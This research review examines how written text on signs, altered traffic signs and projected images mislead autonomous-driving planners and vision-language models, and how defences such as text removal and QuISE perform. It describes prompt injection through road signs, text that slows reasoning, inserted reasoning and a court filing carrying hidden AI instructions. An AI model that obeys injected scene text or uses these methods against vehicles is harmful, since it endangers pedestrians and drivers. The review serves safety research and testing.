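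The 89% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the open-loop test, in which the attacker had up to 100 attempts on each sample, and it measures changes in the written reasoning. In the same test, the attacker moved the predicted path by the required metre in only 34% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5. The closed-loop test defines success differently, but its higher rates suggest that small errors build up once the model's decisions move the car.

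When the researchers typed in clearly worded, correctly spelled malicious instructions, the models mostly ignored them. The average path error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres, slightly lower than the 0.93 metres with a neutral prompt. GPT-4o was far more compliant in the CHAI tests.

A driving planner that ignores a typed command could still obey the same words on a sign, because the two inputs play different roles. Alpamayo normally receives a short default prompt, so it may have learned that the prompt's wording hardly matters. Its training also taught it to treat signs as reasons to act.

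### Delay as a harm of its own

A planner can also fail by reaching the right decision too late. A model that reasons in writing produces one token at a time, so longer reasoning delays the plan. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that their corrupted prompts could at least double the length of the reasoning in 25% of open-loop samples for Alpamayo 1 and 10% for Alpamayo 1.5, and that response time rose with length.

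*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks* shows that readable text in a scene can have the same effect on general-purpose models. The researchers asked each model for a one-sentence driving decision on 3,000 road images, with and without four texts they had selected to prolong its reasoning. With the texts, Kimi-VL took 1.15 to 2.24 times as long, Qwen3-VL 1.81 to 3.11 times, and Gemma3 2.25 to 6.96 times. The researchers had used Gemma3 to help select the texts, so its results are the least independent.

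Random text of a similar kind left response times almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times normal, so clutter does not explain the delay. The CHAI experiments lacked this neutral comparison. The attack text also slowed the models when printed on A3 paper. With the sheet just under two metres from a robotic vehicle's camera in an office, response times rose to 4.74 times normal for Kimi-VL and about twice normal for the other two.

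The largest figure in the paper, 16.75 times for Gemma3, comes from a subset of 100 images. On the full set, the same text had a smaller effect than the 6.96 above. The researchers found that a few scenes produced extreme delays, which can raise an average over 100 images.

The delays in seconds don't carry over to a car. In one example, a model took 48 seconds to answer with the selected text in view and 8 seconds with random text, and even 8 seconds is too slow for steering a car. Nvidia's planner took 99 milliseconds in road tests, and slowing it by the factors in the printed-sign test would raise that to between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds. This range is only an illustration and probably an overestimate, because longer reasoning would not slow the other stages of planning.

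Half a second still matters when something steps into the road. The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres each second. Hard braking on a dry road slows it by about 7 metres per second every second, so the braking itself takes 13.8 metres. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead:

- With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car stops after 15.2 metres, well short of the pedestrian.
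- With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it needs 20.7 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.
- With a delay of 1 second, it needs 27.7 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h.

The planner makes the correct decision in all three cases, so a test that scored only the decision would record no failure, even in the run that ended at 37 km/h.

How much a delay matters depends on what has changed since the last plan and on the system's design. Alpamayo's path covers the next 6.4 seconds, so on an empty road the car could keep following it. The danger comes from an event that wasn't planned for. In an advisory design like Waymo's, a slow VLM would delay only its advice.

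### Whether removing the written step helps

If false signs affect steering through a planner's written reasoning, a planner that doesn't write out its reasoning, such as XPENG's second-generation VLA, should be less vulnerable to them.

The best evidence for this view comes from *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in which Uber researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning with their own text while keeping every other input the same. On an empty simulated road, reasoning that described a stopped car made the vehicle travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. When the researchers put obstacles in the road and inserted reasoning that described the way as clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a stationary car every time. With the model's own reasoning, the car had stopped for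 all of these obstacles.

Training a planner to match its explanations also makes it more susceptible to inserted reasoning. In the same experiment, inserted reasoning moved the path of Alpamayo 1.5, which has had extra training of this kind, three to five times as much as that of the older version.

Preventing delay is a simpler reason to remove the model's written reasoning. Overly long reasoning cannot slow a model that writes nothing and does a fixed amount of computation for each frame.

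Other researchers doubt that the written reasoning matters much. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models, including both Alpamayo versions. Any change of wording might disturb a model a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

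effect of meaning = path change after altered reasoning − path change after a paraphrase

The effect was small in all four models compared with that of blanking the cameras. Chembu and colleagues found no effect in one scene, where Alpamayo 1.5 kept to the same path whatever reasoning they gave it. If the reasoning barely affects the path, removing it will not provide much protection, because a sign could still affect the path directly through the image.

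Some models respond to inserted text without following its meaning. ORION, another driving model, slowed down just as much when Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words of its reasoning into nonsense. A written reasoning step therefore does not show that a car acts on the meaning of that step.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an effect can be small compared with that of a change as drastic as blanking the cameras and still be dangerous. In the Uber experiment, the inserted reasoning shortened each two-second prediction by less than 40 centimetres on average, but the shortfall grew to 15 or 20 metres as the car drove. *ICR-Drive* (2026), which tests altered driving instructions, likewise argues for closed-loop testing because misreadings can compound over time.

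The Uber results may also be too high. Alpamayo was trained on data from real roads, which look different from CARLA's graphics, so it may have relied more on the text because it was less confident about the images. Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. Manalu's team, by contrast, worked partly with Nvidia's road recordings.

On this evidence, removing the written reasoning step probably protects a car from one kind of delay. It is still unclear whether this also protects the car from wrong decisions, because in all these experiments the researchers changed the reasoning themselves instead of using a sign to change it.

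A direct test would compare two versions of one planner with the same vision encoder and driving data, one that writes its reasoning and one that outputs only a path. This is feasible because Nvidia has already trained a path-only version of Alpamayo for comparison. Researchers would run both versions on the same closed-loop routes with no sign, an irrelevant sign and a false sign, and record collisions, deviations and response times. If the false sign caused fewer failures in the path-only version, that would indicate that writing the reasoning contributes to the failures.

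A further step would show how the false sign affected the steering. The researchers would leave the sign in view but give the model the reasoning it had written without the sign. If the car then drove normally, the sign had acted through the written reasoning. If the car still drove incorrectly, the sign had an effect through the image that removing the written reasoning would not prevent.

The routes would also need genuine temporary signs, such as one marking a road closure. Without them, a planner that could not read would get the best score.

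## Tests of altered traffic signs on classifiers and production cars

None of the experiments with readable text used a car that the public can buy. Researchers have tested altered traffic signs on such cars since 2019, so this older work is the best evidence of how well laboratory results carry over to production vehicles. It targets traffic sign recognition, software that finds signs in a camera image and labels each one by type.

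### From laboratory classifiers to cars

The best-known early result comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier labeled it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They had built the classifier, knew its inner workings and cropped each image around the sign by hand. The rate averaged 70% with looser cropping.

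A car also has to find the sign in the whole scene before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool detectors, the software that finds the sign. Eykholt's group later extended the method to one such detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then described the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system, and in 2024 another team used the Eykholt group's method to hide a stop sign from a production car.

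*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (McAfee, 2020) describes tests in which two 2016 Teslas read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph. In a demonstration, one began accelerating towards 85 mph before the testers braked. A 2020 vehicle with a newer camera from the same supplier, Mobileye, did not appear vulnerable, although McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited.

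Also in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* that a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye driver-warning system treated briefly displayed images as real objects. A false road sign inside an advertisement on a digital billboard made the Tesla stop suddenly. In *SLAP* (2020), a projection onto a genuine stop sign hid it from several recognition models. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a projected pattern that made a vehicle misjudge the distance to the car ahead and brake. That attack exploited depth perception and involved no sign.

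### Four cars on a car park roof

After the McAfee test, the robotics professor Missy Cummings told Fortune (2020) that the weakness wasn't specific to Tesla or Mobileye. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later tested whether one attack would work on many makes of car. They presented their study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

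The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, it lists five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four it used. The team reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from recognition software, all of which had already worked on models other than those they were developed on. It prepared each attack on two publicly available models, then drove the cars past the printed results. A run counted as a successful attack if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

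Only one of the cars recognised both stop signs and speed limits, which left 30 combinations of method, preparation model, car and sign. The team ran each combination three times.

| Car | Sign | Remembers the sign after it disappears | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
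| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar academic models. The two successful attacks were both against the same car's stop sign recognition and worked in all three runs, so a production car can still be completely vulnerable to a particular sign.

Laboratory scores did not predict which methods would work on production cars. The method with the best record on unfamiliar models, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle. Poor reproduction probably does not explain this failure, because Wang and colleagues almost exactly matched the original score on the model its inventors had used. The method behind the 2017 stickers was one of the two that worked, despite having the worst record on unfamiliar models, 18.9%.

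The 6.7% success rate may understate the risk. An attack that fails in all three trials could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The team also drove on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof of the parking structure. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. Hiding a sign for four seconds should be easier than for 22, so success rates on a real road could be higher.

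Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They count every car sold by the five candidate brands, including the one brand they didn't test, and assume that all of a brand's models recognise signs in the same way.

In announcing the study, UC Irvine (2025) warned that such attacks can lead to speeding and unintended emergency braking. The tests do not show this directly, because the researchers recorded what the cars displayed, not how they drove.

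### How remembering a sign changes the odds

The team suspected that the cars' memory for signs partly explained why laboratory and road results differed. To test this, it showed each parked car a genuine sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars acted in every trial as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, regardless of the time elapsed.

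Memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one. To hide a sign, an attack has to work during the whole approach, since one clear view is enough for the car to remember it. A false sign needs to fool the car only once. Suppose that an attack has a probability p of working during any interval long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that the approach contains n such intervals. In simplified form, the study's formulas are:

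chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

n = distance at which the car can see the sign ÷ (speed × time needed to memorise it)

If p is 50% and n is 5, the attacker hides a real sign in 3% of approaches and plants a false one in 97%. A laboratory that averaged its results over all video frames would report a 50% success rate for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues used this approach to rescore tests in which they had filmed printed stop signs outdoors and run the footage through academic models. When the attacker knew a model's inner workings, the three methods for hiding a sign succeeded in an average of 57%, 87% and 48% of frames. Accounting for memory lowered these rates to 7%, 45% and 5%. One method also had a version that plants a false stop sign. Against models unfamiliar to the attacker, and with memory included, the false sign succeeded 64%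 of the time and the hiding version 12%.

The formulas probably exaggerate the difference because they treat the intervals as independent. Consecutive views of a sign look similar, so an attack that works in one interval will often work in the next.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on production cars either. All six attacks on car C1 failed even though it had no such memory, and car C2, the only car that the attacks fooled, did remember stop signs. The makers may use models that differ from the academic ones in ways that matter more, but outsiders cannot inspect those models to find out.

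### False signs and newer methods

Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study with some of the same researchers, tested patterns that people see as advertising or graffiti but recognition software labels as a traffic sign. These are not strictly altered signs, since no real sign is involved.

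The patterns succeeded in 97% of runs on two production cars from leading brands, with ten runs per scenario. In simulation, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time. The contrast with 6.7% fits the prediction that planting a sign is easier than hiding one, but the newer method Ma and colleagues used could also explain it.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026), describes several newer attacks that depend on light. Reflected sunlight led a classifier to read a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h, and shadows have also caused misreadings. One group caused misreadings with LED light whose effect people could not see. Another used reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and mislead recognition software only when headlights shine on them. Posters on the road surface have also made camera systems report objects that did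 not exist.

The survey concludes that sensor input is the most exposed part of a vehicle in practice, because an attacker needs only a line of sight and a cheap object such as a printed sign. The same kind of attacker is also a concern for readable text.

Gupta and Passerone also complain that studies use such different data, models and measures that designers cannot easily compare them. They propose that researchers report collisions, emergency braking and driver interventions alongside the attack success rate. Most research on altered signs and on readable text does not report all of these measures.

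### What carries over to readable text

Distance, angle and light affect both kinds of attack. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) treats surviving such changes as a basic requirement for any physical attack. The effects on altered signs can be irregular. In the sticker study, one classifier misread the sign from ten feet away when it was viewed head-on or from 30 degrees to the side, but read it correctly from 15 degrees. In the rescored tests, the sticker method worked in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres.

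Readable text has a more predictable effect, at least in the small-vehicle tests by Ling's team, where attacks succeeded far less often at five metres than at one, presumably because the model has to be close enough to read the words. Tests of either kind of sign should therefore cover the whole approach, and should be run at night as well as by day because a daytime test would miss the patches that act only in headlights.

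*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out that lidar can't compensate for a misread sign, and the same is true of readable text. Lidar can still show that an action would end in a collision, so it could help stop a car from obeying a sign that directs it into a parked lorry.

A misread sign also has to change the car's movement before it can hurt anyone. In the McAfee test, the car sped up in response to the false speed limit only because it had a cruise control feature that could adopt the limit and the driver had turned that feature on by double-tapping a lever. McAfee had moved from stop signs to speed limits partly because cars of the time didn't brake for stop signs. In a language-conditioned planner, the same model may read the sign and choose the path, which leaves fewer separate steps at which an attack could fail. A safety layer or a map check can still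 intervene, so researchers have to measure the car's movement for both kinds of system.

The effect of memory may matter most for testing. False written signs usually add something to the scene, so they resemble planted signs more than hidden ones. The low success rate on the four production cars is therefore weak evidence about false written signs. If a planner obeyed a false board in 5% of looks and remembered what it had read, the board would have a 23% chance of working at least once in five independent looks. None of the studies of language-conditioned planners described so far tested for this kind of memory. Some mistakes last even without memory, because a car that has turned around at a false closure board is already on another road.

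It is unclear whether readable text would lose as much of its effect on production cars as the altered signs did, and finding out would require testing a production car that has a language-conditioned planner. Altered signs exploit quirks of the model the attacker prepared them on, which another model may not share. Models that can read words interpret them in roughly the same way, which is a reason to expect readable text to transfer better. The signs that Ling's team prepared on other models did transfer well. But in the CHAI study, GPT-4o was sensitive to small changes in a sign, which suggests that the effect of readable signs also depends partly on the model's quirks.

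### Where readable text differs

A sign classifier assigns each sign a label from a fixed list. One of the classifiers in the sticker study had labels for 17 types of sign, so it could mislabel one type as another in only 17 × 16 = 272 ways. A test laboratory could check every one, and engineers could write a rule for each, such as ignoring an 85 mph limit on a residential street. A classifier that works properly has no label for a handmade board with an unfamiliar instruction.

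A language model accepts any sentence, and a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows a thousand trillion strings of five words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. The possible results are more limited, because the car can only change its speed or direction in response to a sign. This is a reason to organise tests around dangerous movements instead of lists of phrases.

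Another difference is that altered signs depend on changes that people overlook. Eykholt's team designed its stickers to resemble ordinary graffiti. Ma and colleagues count legible lettering as a failure, and they criticise an earlier method because 68% of the participants in their user study recognised its patterns as traffic signs, sometimes from the letters left in them. But any passer-by who knows the language can read a written command, and an investigator can find it in the car's recordings, which should help after an incident. This visibility helps less beforehand, because people may not recognise a short instruction on a board as an attack.

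Responses to legible signs are also harder to score. The right answer for an altered stop sign is whatever a person would read. But a system may read a false, legible sign exactly as a person would and still be wrong to act on it, as in some of the CHAI trials.

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes how researchers used a drone to project a traffic sign, which a Mobileye driver-warning system recognised as real. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*, the company replied that there was no flaw, because the system had correctly recognised an image of a street sign. This defence is reasonable for a device that only warns a driver, but much weaker for a car that acts on the sign itself. Mobileye reportedly considered the same level of recognition sufficient for semi-autonomous vehicles.

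The difference also affects what mathematics can promise. Some defences for image classifiers come with a proof of the following form:

the output stays the same for every altered image whose difference from the original is no larger than ε

Here ε is a fixed limit, for example on the total change in pixel values. Such a proof suits stickers and faint patterns, which alter a sign but leave it recognisable. A new board can completely change thousands of pixels, far exceeding any small limit. The CHAI paper's abstract, quoted in *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (Schneier, 2026), therefore calls for defences that "extend beyond traditional adversarial robustness".

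Raising the limit would not solve the problem. A limit large enough to cover a whole new board would also cover the few letters that differ between "road open" and "road closed", so the proof would guarantee that the car treats both messages the same way. Other proofs limit the area of the change instead of its strength, and a placard fits inside a limited area. But a planner that provably ignored anything of that size would also ignore a road worker's stop sign.

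## What has been seen on public roads

The sign tests by UC Irvine and others were deliberate experiments. In ordinary traffic, cars have mistaken advertising, flags and clothing for traffic signals since at least 2020. Usually nobody had meant to fool the car, and the owner recorded the mistake on a phone. Most of these cars had no language model, so the cases are better evidence of how carmakers handle stray symbols than of how a planner that reads text would behave.

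### Advertisements, flags and a T-shirt

In April 2020, Tesla began releasing a test version of a feature that stops the car at traffic lights and stop signs. Soon afterwards, an owner posted a video of his car slowing for a roadside Burger King sign on a 40 mph road before carrying on, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021). Tesla fixed that error in an update. In April 2021, another owner noticed that his car always came to a full stop in the middle of a road near a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. Business Insider mentions no fix for the billboard error.

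Text can also cause errors in a driving system that doesn't process it as language. Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) describes an owner's video from inside a stationary Model 3. Two flags outside had the word "coop" on them in red and orange, and the car's screen showed traffic lights that changed between red and yellow as the flags moved. The system apparently mistook the round letters for lamps.

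One argument for language models is that a planner that understands what a flag or an advertisement is might avoid such mistakes. However, driving models did relatively badly at dismissing irrelevant objects in the benchmark from Chembu's team.

The best-known case involving a robotaxi dates from 2024. Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stood near the road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and Waymo's driverless Jaguars stopped for him. CarExpert reports that a car drove on when Carr hid the shirt or walked away. CarScoops noted that some viewers objected that the cars might have stopped because a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road. According to CarExpert, Carr then repeated the test from the pavement and the cars still stopped.

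That makes the shirt the likelier explanation, and most road videos get less checking than this. But Carr chose which clips to publish, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists no actual harm. It is unclear whether Waymo changed anything afterwards.

### Speed limits meant for another vehicle

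Some lorries carry a sticker on the back showing a speed limit that applies only to the lorry. A Honda owner's manual on ManualsLib warns that sign recognition may go wrong behind such a lorry, or near a signboard that resembles a traffic sign. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* gives a similar warning about signs attached to other vehicles. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* adds that the system may display signs that "do not exist at all".

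These warnings show that the makers know about the problem, but they don't show how often it happens. A search found no well-documented case of a lorry sticker causing a misreading in traffic, and no study of how often speed assistance gets a limit wrong.

Often a misread speed limit would only put a wrong number on the dashboard, but it can also change the car's speed if cruise control adopts it, as happened in the McAfee test. The maker put the warning in a manual, which leaves the driver to catch the error, and a robotaxi has no driver.

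### Official signs and signals that robotaxis missed

Robotaxis have also failed to obey signs. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 a Waymo made a U-turn in front of a sign prohibiting U-turns. More serious failures followed on freeways.

According to a recall filing published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and planned to fix the problem with a software change.

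Waymo's filing attributes the May events to the system wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception problem, while recognising it but giving another hazard more weight would be a decision problem, as in the CHAI trials where GPT-4o identified a danger and drove on anyway. The distinction matters for written signs, but Waymo didn't specify in the filing which part of the software was responsible, or whether the VLM that advises its planner had any role.

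The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

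On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls that appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other intersections where a person is directing traffic, because cars had failed to stay stopped in response to police hand signals. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed one of the two problems before filing and was still working on the other. For now, Waymo is addressing the closed-lane problem by keeping the cars off freeways.

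Most of these failures involved cones or gestures, not writing, but they affect how makers will treat writing. After a recall like this, a maker has a strong reason to make its cars respond more readily to closure signs and to people directing traffic. That could also make the cars more likely to respond to a false sign, unless they get better at judging who has authority. The remedy in the June filing covers detecting and avoiding construction zones, with no mention of checking whether a closure is genuine.

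In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises the same difficulty with gestures, asking what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. Human drivers face that question too, but they can ask the person or look for a uniform and a patrol car.

### Whether anyone has attacked a car with writing

A brief search of news and web pages up to December 2026 found no documented case, outside research, of someone deliberately using written text to attack a vehicle in traffic. The search was too limited to establish that no such attack has occurred.

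The CHAI study used simulations and a miniature robotic car, as The Drive explained in its article. Headlines about the study in early 2026 could give a different impression, because they described self-driving AI that ink and paper could hijack. InsideEVs reported on a video in which an altered traffic sign misled a Tesla Model 3, but that was a demonstration and did not involve a written command.

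Carr's stop-sign T-shirt is the closest case to an attack using text. He tested it deliberately on cars in traffic, and a stop sign contains a word. But a car can recognise a stop sign from its shape and colour, so his videos don't show that the cars read anything. Carr was also trying to find out what the cars would do, not to cause a crash.

Another near case comes from San Francisco in October 2025. Residents of a dead-end street were tired of Waymos driving in at night and reversing out with their warning sounds on. Somebody put up cones and a home-made "NO WAYMO" sign covering 8pm to 8am, according to Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours*, which cites a report by SFGate. Waymo soon stopped pick-ups and drop-offs on the street, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the sign, the cones or a routine route change was responsible. The sign's writer also asked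 human drivers to put the cones back after passing, which suggests that the writer expected the cones to stop the cars and the words to persuade people.

People do use prompt injection outside research when they have something to gain. In August 2026, SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reported on a litigant who had hidden instructions in a US court filing, in white 3-point type, for any AI reviewing the document to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically. An attack using a placard on a road may leave less evidence, because the attacker can take the placard away, whereas hidden text in a court filing stays on record for anyone to find.

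Some people also have a motive to interfere with robotaxis. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on them. KQED also reported that two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo to demand a passenger's phone number. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver trapped Waymos with cones and threw eggs at them on seven occasions in October 2026.

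None of these people used writing, and they had little reason to, since cones or a person in the road already stop a robotaxi. The lack of written attacks may therefore be due to these easier methods rather than to any resistance in the cars. This explanation wouldn't apply to an attacker who wanted a car to keep moving when it should stop.

### What the available reports leave out

Owners film their cars doing something odd, not the thousands of times the cars pass a billboard without error, so videos can show that an error is possible but not how common it is. Counting posts can be even more misleading. In June 2020, Burger King offered free food to people who posted about their cars mistaking its signs for stop signs. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* found that several Tesla owners posted pictures with the campaign's hashtag, but none of them had reproduced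 the error.

Crash reports are more systematic, but they cover only crashes. A car that stops because of what is printed on a T-shirt, or turns around at a false closure board, may not hit anything and so would not appear in them. Rules that require reports of other incidents could fill part of this gap.

The public version of a crash report may not be enough for an outsider to find out what the car could see. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13664* describes a collision in Los Angeles in January 2026, in which a Waymo had begun to slow for a uniformed police officer directing traffic. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* describes one in Austin in May, at an intersection where police were also directing traffic. Both accounts mention the police, but they might not mention a poster across the street, especially if nobody suspected that it had affected the car. They also leave out the street names and the day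 of the month, so a researcher can't easily go and look for a poster.

The car's maker has much better evidence, including camera recordings and logs of what the planner did. An investigator would need both, since the recordings show which words were in view but not whether they influenced the car. Even with the logs, an investigator might not be able to tell, because a planner's written explanation can be incomplete or absent.

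### How much the lack of reports can prove

Language-conditioned planners have been on sale for only about two years, and XPENG's second-generation model for less than one. Hundreds of thousands of cars have such planners, but most of them drive in China, where an incident may never reach the English-language press. Their drivers can also brake or steer before a wrong decision becomes an incident, and may never learn what caused the decision. Waymo's cars have no driver to intervene, but there are only a few thousand of them.

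The number of reports also depends on how many people try an attack and on whether anyone recognises one:

expected reports = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone recognises and makes public

Suppose, for illustration, that people made 100 attempts, half succeeded, and 1% of the successes became public. The expected number of reports would be 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be about 61%. If 10% became public instead, we would expect 5 reports, and the chance of seeing none would fall below 1%.

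The lack of reports is therefore evidence against frequent attacks with obvious results, particularly on robotaxis in American cities, where even one man throwing eggs makes national news. It is much weaker evidence against attacks that are rare or look like ordinary software faults. It also doesn't show that a car would ignore a false sign, because there may have been no attempts. For the same reason, millions of uneventful miles don't show that a maker's cars resist false signs, unless the maker can show how often the cars encountered them.

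## Tests of defences

Defences against false signs can be placed at several points between the camera and the brakes. Researchers have mostly tested those nearest the camera, and mostly with questions about pictures instead of driving tests. Teymoorianfard and colleagues, who corrupted the typed prompts of Nvidia's planner, describe defences for driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) as "largely unexplored".

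Few of the trials included an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and adjusts to it, though such attackers can succeed far more often. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier defence for language models let through 3% of a fixed set of attacks, but 94% when the attacker could refine each attack across 800 attempts.

### Removing text from the image

The bluntest defence covers the writing in each camera image before the model sees it. This prevents the car from obeying false signs, but also from obeying real ones. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) measured this trade-off on VLMs that answer questions about photographs. Deleting the text most likely to affect an answer worked well against misleading words. But on questions that required reading honest text, one model, Qwen2.5-VL, achieved only about 40% of its normal score.

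Making text harder to read takes fewer resources but also protects less. When Lu and colleagues changed only the look of misleading words, for example by blurring or rotating them, average accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. Changing or removing the meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% on images with no added text. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of instructions written on images, includes tests of compression and lower resolution on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without defences, the models followed the attacker in 47%, 47% and 85% of trials respectively, and no single defence in the study brought all three rates close to zero. The defences would probably do worse in real use, because the attacker in the study had not adapted to them.

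A filter could instead cover only what looks suspicious. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on a benchmark for Dolphins, a driving model. A network tries to redraw each block of the image. If the blocks it redraws badly form a cluster, the filter treats them as an attack and greys them out. A second part of the system adjusts the typed prompt when the whole image contains faint noise. Together, the two parts raised overall scores, which combine accuracy with ratings of the model's language, by 4.89%. However, the attacks were patches and noise, and legible boards are ordinary on a street, so the trial doesn't show whether the filter would catch a malicious one or how often it would grey out a genuine sign.

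Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested a different filter on Nvidia's planners. It removes stray symbols from the typed prompt and corrects misspelled words using a small vocabulary. The filter made the attacks succeed much less often and added almost no delay, but it does not process the camera image. Even if it did, a false sign may have no spelling errors to correct.

### Replacing the text, or muting the model's response to it

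Lu and colleagues published QuISE in August 2026 as an alternative to deletion. The model first picks out any text that might affect its answer, and a separate text detector locates it. The software then makes two edited copies of the image, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. The model answers the question for both copies, and a simple rule settles the result:

final answer = the edited answer, if both copies give the same valid answer; otherwise the answer to the original image

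Tests of QuISE used four vision-language models and 8,558 attacked images per model. When misleading text had turned a right answer into a wrong one, QuISE restored the right answer in 68% to 75% of cases. A prompt telling the model to inspect suspicious text before answering did so in only 19% to 29%. QuISE made wrong about 1% or fewer of the answers that were already right.

QuISE also preserved more of the models' reading ability than deletion did. Qwen2.5-VL retained 80% of its normal score on questions about honest text, compared with 40% when the software made only one edited copy. The second copy helps because an answer that depends on the text usually changes when the replacement words change. If the answers from the two copies differ, the model uses the original image.

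That safeguard might not work for driving. Suppose the image contains a genuine "road closed" board. Both edited copies replace its words with something irrelevant, and the planner's answer for both is to drive on. Because the answers match, the rule discards the genuine sign. This kind of false agreement is more likely in driving because a planner often has only a few actions to choose from, while questions about text have many possible answers. QuISE also has to find and replace the text, then get at least three answers for each edited image. A planner that has to produce a path in about a tenth of a second could hardly do all this on every frame.

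In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues presented a faster approach in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They changed the vision encoder rather than the image. These encoders contain attention heads, small units that each control how much one part of the image influences another. The researchers looked for the heads that respond mainly to lettering.

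They added words to 1,280 ordinary photographs, so they knew where the text was. In each head they then tested many random directions, each standing for a feature the head might detect, and calculated how much each patch of the image contributed to it:

influence of a patch = attention to the patch × (signal at the patch − attention-weighted average signal)

From the positive influences they computed a score for each head:

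text score = average influence of text patches ÷ (average influence of text patches + average influence of other patches)

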